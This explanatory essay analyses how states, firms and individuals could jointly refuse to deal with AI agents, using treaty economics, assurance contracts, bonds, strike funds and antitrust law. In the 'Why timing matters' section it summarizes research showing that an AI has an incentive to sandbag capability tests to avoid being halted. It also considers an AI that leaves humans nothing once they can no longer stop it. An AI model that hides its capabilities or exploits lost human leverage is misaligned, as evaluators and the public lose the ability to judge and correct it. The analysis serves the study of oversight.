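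Members have more reason to carry out a threatened tariff than a threatened export ban. A large importer can gain from a modest tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business, while a country that stops exporting chips loses the sales. Nordhaus recognised that governments would have to change trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation against it.

An AI club could put a tariff on everything it imported from states that admitted unapproved agents. Customs officers would not need to know which goods the agents had helped to make. But the tariff has to cost a state at least as much as it would gain from the agents. If a state sells goods worth a fifth of its income to the club, a 10 per cent tariff costs it at most about 2 per cent of its income. If agents raised its income by 5 per cent, it would do better to admit them and pay the tariff. Nordhaus's results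 at $100 a ton show the same limit.

A state could join the club to avoid the tariff and still let agents operate through companies with human directors. Other members would struggle to prove that an agent was making the companies' decisions, much as workers on RentAHuman could not tell who was hiring them.

### Side payments

Members can also pay outsiders to join. In the example with a benefit of 2, a fourth member would raise the gain of each of the first three by 2, or 6 in total. The fourth state loses 3 by joining, so the others could pay it 3.3 and everyone would be better off. Each of the three would then gain 1.9 instead of 1.

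The payment creates a new problem, because one of the three could now leave, save its contribution and get 6 while the others continued. In *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (1993), Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco found that payments among identical countries can enlarge a treaty only if some countries first commit to staying in. Payments are more effective when states differ, because those with the most to gain can compensate those with the most to lose.

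The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra time, and in 1990 its members set up a fund to help them pay for substitutes. China and India joined soon afterwards. China later accepted money to close its factories making CFCs, one of the main groups of controlled chemicals. In 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of one CFC, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although members had reported almost no production. A second team traced roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

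The factories may have been hiding from the Chinese government as well as from other countries, so a state can break a treaty without intending to. Scientists caught the factories because CFC-11 escapes into air that anyone can sample. An AI agent leaves no comparable trace. Satellites may detect a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its computers run approved software.

An AI treaty could share tax revenue from approved AI services with states that lost business by refusing other agents, or offer those states cheap access to the services. A state might take the money and secretly admit other agents anyway. Paying states for each agent they shut down would be particularly easy to abuse, because a state could start agents just to shut them down. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories similarly produced extra waste gas so that they could sell credits for destroying it.

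### Why timing matters

The AI side's bargaining position may improve while states negotiate. Mohseni studies this in Theorem 5, which treats humans as one party and the AI as another with its own goals. After a first agreement, humans can stop moving to more capable and independent AI and keep the terms they have. If they continue, the two sides bargain again, and by then the AI may need people less, be able to harm them more, and have more bargaining power.

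Humans halt when they expect the second agreement to be worse for them than the first. Both sides can then miss a large gain. In one of Mohseni's examples, an AI starts with a fifth of the bargaining power and can produce a fifth of its output on its own. If the AI places no weight on human welfare, humans get about 62 per cent of resources under the model's formula. In the second period, the AI is fifty times as capable, and resources are more than three times as productive in human hands. Humans would then need only about 19 per cent of resources to be as well off as before.

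If the AI could commit in advance to leaving humans 19 per cent, its own output would rise from less than 1 to about 81, and humans would lose nothing by continuing. But once humans could no longer halt, an AI that no longer needed them and did not care about their welfare would leave them nothing. Humans who foresaw this would halt. Mohseni tried many combinations of later independence and bargaining power in this example, and humans halted in 65 per cent of them even though both sides could have done better.

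A binding promise would prevent the waste, but Mohseni notes that it must restrain a party that may later outthink its enforcers. As with a promise to share profits, humans can get better terms by settling such a promise early, so states have a reason not to wait for every state to sign. Eight states might get more from a treaty today than ten would after the AI side has found other suppliers.

Negotiators may prefer a treaty that postpones the burdens of halting AI development until a model reaches a certain level of capability. But an AI that expects humans to halt it if it seems highly capable has a reason to do badly on tests, as Mohseni shows in Theorem 6. If being allowed to continue is worth 10 to the AI and evaluators catch 60 per cent of attempts to hide, hiding has an expected benefit of 4, so the AI gains by hiding whenever the drawbacks are smaller than that. An AI that cared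 about people could have the same incentive, so a low score would show neither that a model was weak nor that it was safe. Mohseni recommends against basing a decision to halt on capability alone.

All this assumes that humanity can halt as a single party. Even if ten states would each prefer to halt together, they still face Barrett's problem, because each may do better by continuing while the others stop.

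### What existed in December 2026

Some researchers have published full designs for a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction from AI, released *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in 2025. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing power used in training, prohibit some research and track AI chips to check compliance. *A Narrow Path* (2024) calls for a 20-year ban on superintelligence. Both proposals mainly aim to stop the building of more capable AI, though chip tracking would also help states withhold computing power from existing agents. The institute acknowledges that the political will for its proposal does not yet exist.

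Governments have agreed to much less. In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and promised a channel for reporting incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Plans for the November talks included sharing testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Two days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

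The channel does not require countries to refuse anything at a loss to themselves, so it easily passes Barrett's test. Each country can benefit from an early warning and loses little by staying in. But a government can conceal an embarrassing incident, or may never hear of it. No federal law requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and companies in neither country supply the information the channel would need, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

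Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Cheating would be hard to detect, because an officer who approves every recommendation within a second looks much like one who considers each of them.

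Trump has said that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). Refusing to deal with AI agents could easily cost that much. In early December the two leaders were days away from their fourth meeting of the year (The Korea Times, 2026, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*). Frequent meetings may help them build trust, but they had announced no penalties for leaving an agreement and no rewards for joining one.

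The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is not a treaty. The signatories promised internal controls, a safety team, independent audits and a board committee to follow up problems. The one-page document creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. Delo adds that it neither requires companies to notify regulators nor sets deadlines for reporting.

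A company could therefore leave the Accord, or quietly neglect it, without a formal penalty. Companies that never join lose little, though they may face some legal risk. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If courts treated the Accord as the normal standard of care, ignoring it could be expensive.

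The government is poorly equipped to check on the signatories. Its testing centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026)).

### Evidence that a treaty can hold

High membership would be weak evidence that a treaty works if members gave up almost nothing by joining. Better evidence would be a state that stayed in after AI agents had become more profitable, or an outsider that joined only after members began to restrict its trade. Imposing those restrictions on an ally would be even stronger evidence, since an ally is the outsider that members would most like to excuse.

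States could test verification before relying on it. One government might hide a known number of chips or unapproved agents on its territory, and inspectors from other states could try to find them. If they found 40 per cent, a state that cheated would face a 40 per cent chance of a penalty, so the penalty would have to be more than 2.5 times the gain from cheating to deter it. A government that volunteers for the exercise may hide things less carefully than a real cheat, which would make the detection rate look too high.

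The incident channel between Washington and Beijing allows a smaller test. If one government uses it to report a serious failure by its own country's AI before the other finds out, it will have given up something for the arrangement. A warning sent only after the news has leaked would be weak evidence of commitment.

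## Contracts that firms and individuals have reason to keep

Firms and individuals can usually sue one another for breaking a contract, whereas no court can make states keep a treaty. So people who want to refuse together could write contracts that make defection unprofitable, as long as the terms address the reason their refusal might fail. In this section, "the AI side" means AI agents and the people they serve.

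| Why a refusal might fail | Contract term that could help |
|---|---|
| Each member fears refusing alone | A conditional pledge, which binds signers only if enough others sign |
| Nobody signs the pledge because nobody expects it to succeed | A dominant assurance contract, under which signers receive money if too few sign |
| The AI side pays members to leave | A bond, which a member loses by dealing with the AI side |
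| The AI side makes good offers to a few members only | A most-favoured-nation clause, which makes any special offer due to everyone |
| Some members cannot afford to keep refusing | A strike fund |
| People enjoy what the refusal wins without taking part | Benefits for members only, and expulsion for defectors |

### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that must build a dike to stop a flood. Anyone who works on the dike while others stay home wastes effort worth 100. If everyone helps, each person gets 900, but someone who stays home while the others finish the dike gets 950.

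The mayor could announce that work will start only if enough people turn up. Then nobody risks wasting the 100, but staying at home is still tempting. If work will start only when the whole town agrees to help, anyone who stays at home causes the flood and gets nothing, so each person does better by helping if the others will.

The ten groups could likewise sign a pledge to refuse that takes effect only when all ten have signed. But any one group could then block the pledge, so the AI side could save 50 by paying a single group slightly more than 5 not to sign. If nine signatures were enough, it would have to pay two groups a total of about 8.9. If eight were enough, it would have to pay three groups a total of 11.4, the same as the price of breaking a refusal that has already begun. Eight is therefore the best number for this pledge, since a refusal by seven groups wins nothing.

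The groups do not have to agree on one number. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) proposes a scheme in which each person names the smallest total number of contributors at which they would contribute too. Suppose the contribution is refusing, and three groups name eight, four name nine and three name ten. All ten then refuse. If one of the groups that named ten drops out, the other two that named ten no longer have to refuse. That leaves only seven, so the groups that named eight or nine no longer have to refuse either.

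Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if people name only numbers that cannot leave them worse off, and keep switching when they see a better one, the scheme settles only on outcomes in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In the ten-group example, a group that can get 1 by dealing can safely name eight, because eight refusers win 2.50 each. If the AI side offers it 4, only ten is safe. If the offer is 6, no number is safe. Conditional pledges help groups that want to refuse together, but they do not protect against an offer worth more than refusing.

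### Money for signers if the pledge fails

Tabarrok points out that even a small inconvenience, such as having to walk to the town hall to sign, can make a conditional pledge fail, because people who expect it to fail don't sign. His solution is the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser promises to pay the signers if too few people sign.

Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), an essay by Tabarrok, describes a project that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. The organiser asks each of them for $80 and goes ahead only if all ten agree. If the bonus for signing a failed contract is, say, $5, each person faces these payoffs:

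| | The other nine sign | At least one other does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | $20 | $5 |
| Do not sign | $0 | $0 |

Signing is better whatever the others do, so game theorists call it a dominant choice. Because signers get the bonus if the contract fails, even someone who expects it to fail has a reason to sign. If everyone reasons this way, all ten sign and the organiser never pays a bonus.

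If people who don't sign can still share the benefit, this works only when the contract requires everyone to sign. If nine signatures were enough, the tenth person could get the $100 without paying, and Tabarrok shows that exactly nine people would sign. The contract does not need to require everyone if only signers can benefit. In the ten-group example, only refusers share the winnings, so a contract that required eight signatures could still attract all ten groups. If the groups were instead refusing in order to win a safety rule that protects everyone, two of them would stay out.

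In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) tested refund bonuses on 280 students at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student knew privately what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100. If a group fell short, its members got their money back. In some campaigns they also got a bonus of 20 per cent of their pledge, and in others only pledges from the first minute earned the bonus.

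| Bonus if the campaign fails | Campaigns that succeeded | Average shortfall in failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% on all pledges | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% on pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

Both bonuses clearly helped, though the difference between them could be due to chance. The early bonus cost the organiser less and brought in an average of 234 by the halfway point, compared with about 165 in the other campaigns. In failed campaigns without a bonus, about two students in ten gave nothing, compared with fewer than one in ten in failed campaigns with one. Campaigns succeeded less often as the sessions went on, because students increasingly waited until the last few seconds to see what others would do.

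Nobody offered these students money to hold back, as the AI side would, and a refund bonus gives little protection against such offers. If a pledge needs all ten groups and nine have signed, the tenth compares the 5 it could win by joining the refusal with whatever the AI side offers it. The bonus doesn't affect that choice. The AI side could pay the tenth group 5.01, and the organiser would then owe bonuses to the other nine, a risk few organisers would take against a rich opponent.

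The organiser also has to know roughly what success is worth to people, which is harder if firms hide how much they want to deal with AI agents. In one of Tabarrok's examples, people's valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and some maximum. A profit-maximising organiser then sets terms under which the contract succeeds only about half the time, even if the project costs nothing. Offering a bonus can help to show that a project is strong. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that organisers with strong projects are more willing to offer one because they are less likely to have to pay it. A bonus could therefore offset the impression of strength that the AI side creates when it starts making offers.

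### Bonds that defectors lose

A group that has signed a pledge can still break it. To discourage this, each group could deposit a bond with an outside fund and lose it if it deals with the AI side before the refusal ends.

Without bonds, the AI side can pay three groups 11.4 to leave and save 50. If each group has deposited a bond of B, the AI side also has to make up for three lost bonds, so the price rises to 11.4 + 3B. The AI side gains nothing once

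11.4 + 3B = 50

which gives a bond of about 12.9. Buying fewer groups would not be worthwhile either, since one would cost 17.9 and save 15, and two would cost 34.6 and save 30.

The AI side can reimburse any bond, so a bond protects the refusal only if it is too large to be worth reimbursing. A bond of 5 would still leave the AI side with a gain of 23.6. Even a bond of 12.9 may be too small, because it is enough only if each group that sells also demands what it could have won by refusing. Groups that expect the refusal to fail anyway would ask only for their bonds back, so the AI side could buy three groups for about 38.6. Three bonds of 16.7 would come to 50 by themselves.

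These bonds are large for groups that can win only 5 each. Ten bonds of 12.9 come to 129, more than the total gain from cooperation. The groups lose little if the fund invests the money and pays them the return. If it pays nothing, and they could have earned 5 per cent a year elsewhere, each loses about 0.64 a year, which adds up to more than 5 after eight years. Poor groups may also be unable to raise the money. A richer group could lend it to them, but if a borrower defected and never repaid, the lender would bear the loss and the bond would not have deterred anyone.

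### Clauses that make special offers expensive

A most-favoured-nation clause entitles a party to the best terms the other side gives anyone else. If all ten groups had this clause in their existing contracts with the AI side, the AI side would have to extend any special offer equally to all ten. It would then have to give up the full 50 if the groups trusted one another to refuse, but almost nothing if they expected one another to sell.

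The groups would therefore also need a pledge or bonds. They would need to get the clause early, because an AI side that expected a refusal would have little reason to agree to it.

The groups could get a similar result without the AI side's consent by agreeing to share any payment equally. A group that received 50 would then keep only 5, so inducing the first departure would cost the AI side as much as it saves by breaking the refusal. But the AI side could easily disguise a payment by selling a group cheap computing power or buying something unrelated from it at a generous price. Equal treatment can also make groups less eager to unite, as it did for Latin American debtors in the 1980s.

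### Strike funds and membership rules

Some members lose much more than others by refusing. Suppose three of the ten groups each lose 3 in sales during the refusal. The first to leave gives up 5 but avoids the loss of 3, so it will leave for a payment of 2. The second will leave for 0.89, and the third will leave without any payment. The AI side can break the refusal for 2.89 instead of 11.4. If each of the ten groups pays 0.9 into a strike fund, the fund can cover the three groups' losses and raise the price of breaking the refusal back to 11.4. The fund has to stop paying any group that makes a deal with the AI side.

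A fund also has to last longer than the AI side can wait. In 2023, the United Auto Workers, an American union, had about $825 million in its strike fund and paid strikers $500 a week. A strike by all of its roughly 146,000 members at the three big Detroit carmakers would have emptied the fund in about eleven weeks, so the union struck a few plants at a time. A limited strike like this might hurt a carmaker with little inventory, but not an AI company with enough chips for two years.

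Unions also use membership rules to hold a strike together. The strongest was the closed shop, in which an employer agreed to hire only union members. If the union expelled a worker for strike-breaking, the worker also lost the job. Congress banned closed shops in 1947. American unions can still fine members who work during a strike, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that members can avoid the fine by resigning first. Resigning wouldn't let a member escape a bond in the same way, because the member has already handed over the money.

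Freelancers who take errands from AI agents could form an association that offered cheap insurance and expelled anyone who worked for agents during a refusal. If membership were worth $50 a month, the threat of expulsion might stop a member from taking a $25 errand. It would be much less likely to stop a member from accepting a steady job.

### Secret deals, lenient members and biased judges

A group loses its bond only if someone finds out that it has dealt with the AI side. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the bond has to double to about 25.7. The fund could pay part of each lost bond to whoever exposed the deal, which would give a firm's employees a reason to report it. But the AI side knows about every deal it makes, so it could report its own suppliers through a third party and use the rewards to recover some of what it had paid them.

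Members may also decide not to enforce the penalty. After three groups have sold and the refusal has failed, the other seven gain nothing by enforcing it. If the members can amend the contract, the AI side could pay each of the seven 1 to vote for returning all the bonds. Breaking the refusal would then cost the AI side 18.4 instead of 50. To prevent this, the contract could promise forfeited bonds to a charity and require the charity's consent to any change. The charity would lose 38.6 by agreeing, so its consent would be expensive to buy.

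Whoever decides whether a group has broken the contract could also be bribed. If an arbitrator accepted 10 to rule that three sales were allowed, the AI side would save 28.6. A panel from several countries would be harder to corrupt than one person. *A Smarter Kickstarter (with Alex Tabarrok)* suggests combining dominant assurance contracts with programs on a blockchain, so that people don't need to trust strangers as much. Such a program could hold the bonds and return them on a fixed date, but it would still depend on someone to report whether a power company had sold electricity to an AI agent through a middleman.

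### Antitrust law

An agreement to refuse may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of some agreements between competitors, but they condemn others, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, without looking at their effects. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a safety motive would probably not save an agreement of the second kind. The law firm says a court would view a joint promise to slow down very differently from an agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

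The same law would probably apply to power companies that agreed not to supply AI agents until the agents paid more. Firms that sell different inputs would face less legal risk, because they do not compete. If an agreement is illegal, the devices above are also less reliable, because a defector could ask a court to return its bond by arguing that the contract was void. Enforcing the contract through a blockchain would not make it legal, and might create a public record of the illegal agreement.

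Individuals face the same problem if they work for themselves. In 1983, about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients at the city's expense stopped taking new cases to demand higher fees. The city raised the fees within weeks, but in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal. Employees can strike because American law exempts unions from antitrust rules. The two shop workers Andon Labs employs could therefore join a union and refuse to work under Luna, but freelancers on RentAHuman would risk a lawsuit if they jointly demanded higher pay from AI agents. Consumers who boycott a company for political reasons have much stronger legal protection.

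On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI services brought such a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies' leaders had agreed to slow development when they publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object only to the companies agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself. If the court accepts that public endorsements can amount to an agreement, conditional pledges between rivals would be even riskier, because each signer explicitly ties its conduct to its competitors'.

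Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). By October, AI companies were seeking a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, since the combination could protect them from new competitors (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety.

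Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that reduce competition. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a specific plan. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity favours sharing technical information about threats but does not settle whether rivals may coordinate how fast they develop AI or when they release it.

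Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Their proposal became part of the annual defence bill, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating the bill's contents at the start of December. As reported, the exemption would let companies warn one another about a dangerous agent, but would not let them agree to stop supplying it.

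Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering companies to slow down, or by forbidding firms to supply unapproved agents. A firm that obeys such a law has not conspired with its rivals, and the government can fine defectors without holding a bond. But the refusers would first have to win over legislators, and the owners of AI companies help fund those legislators' campaigns.
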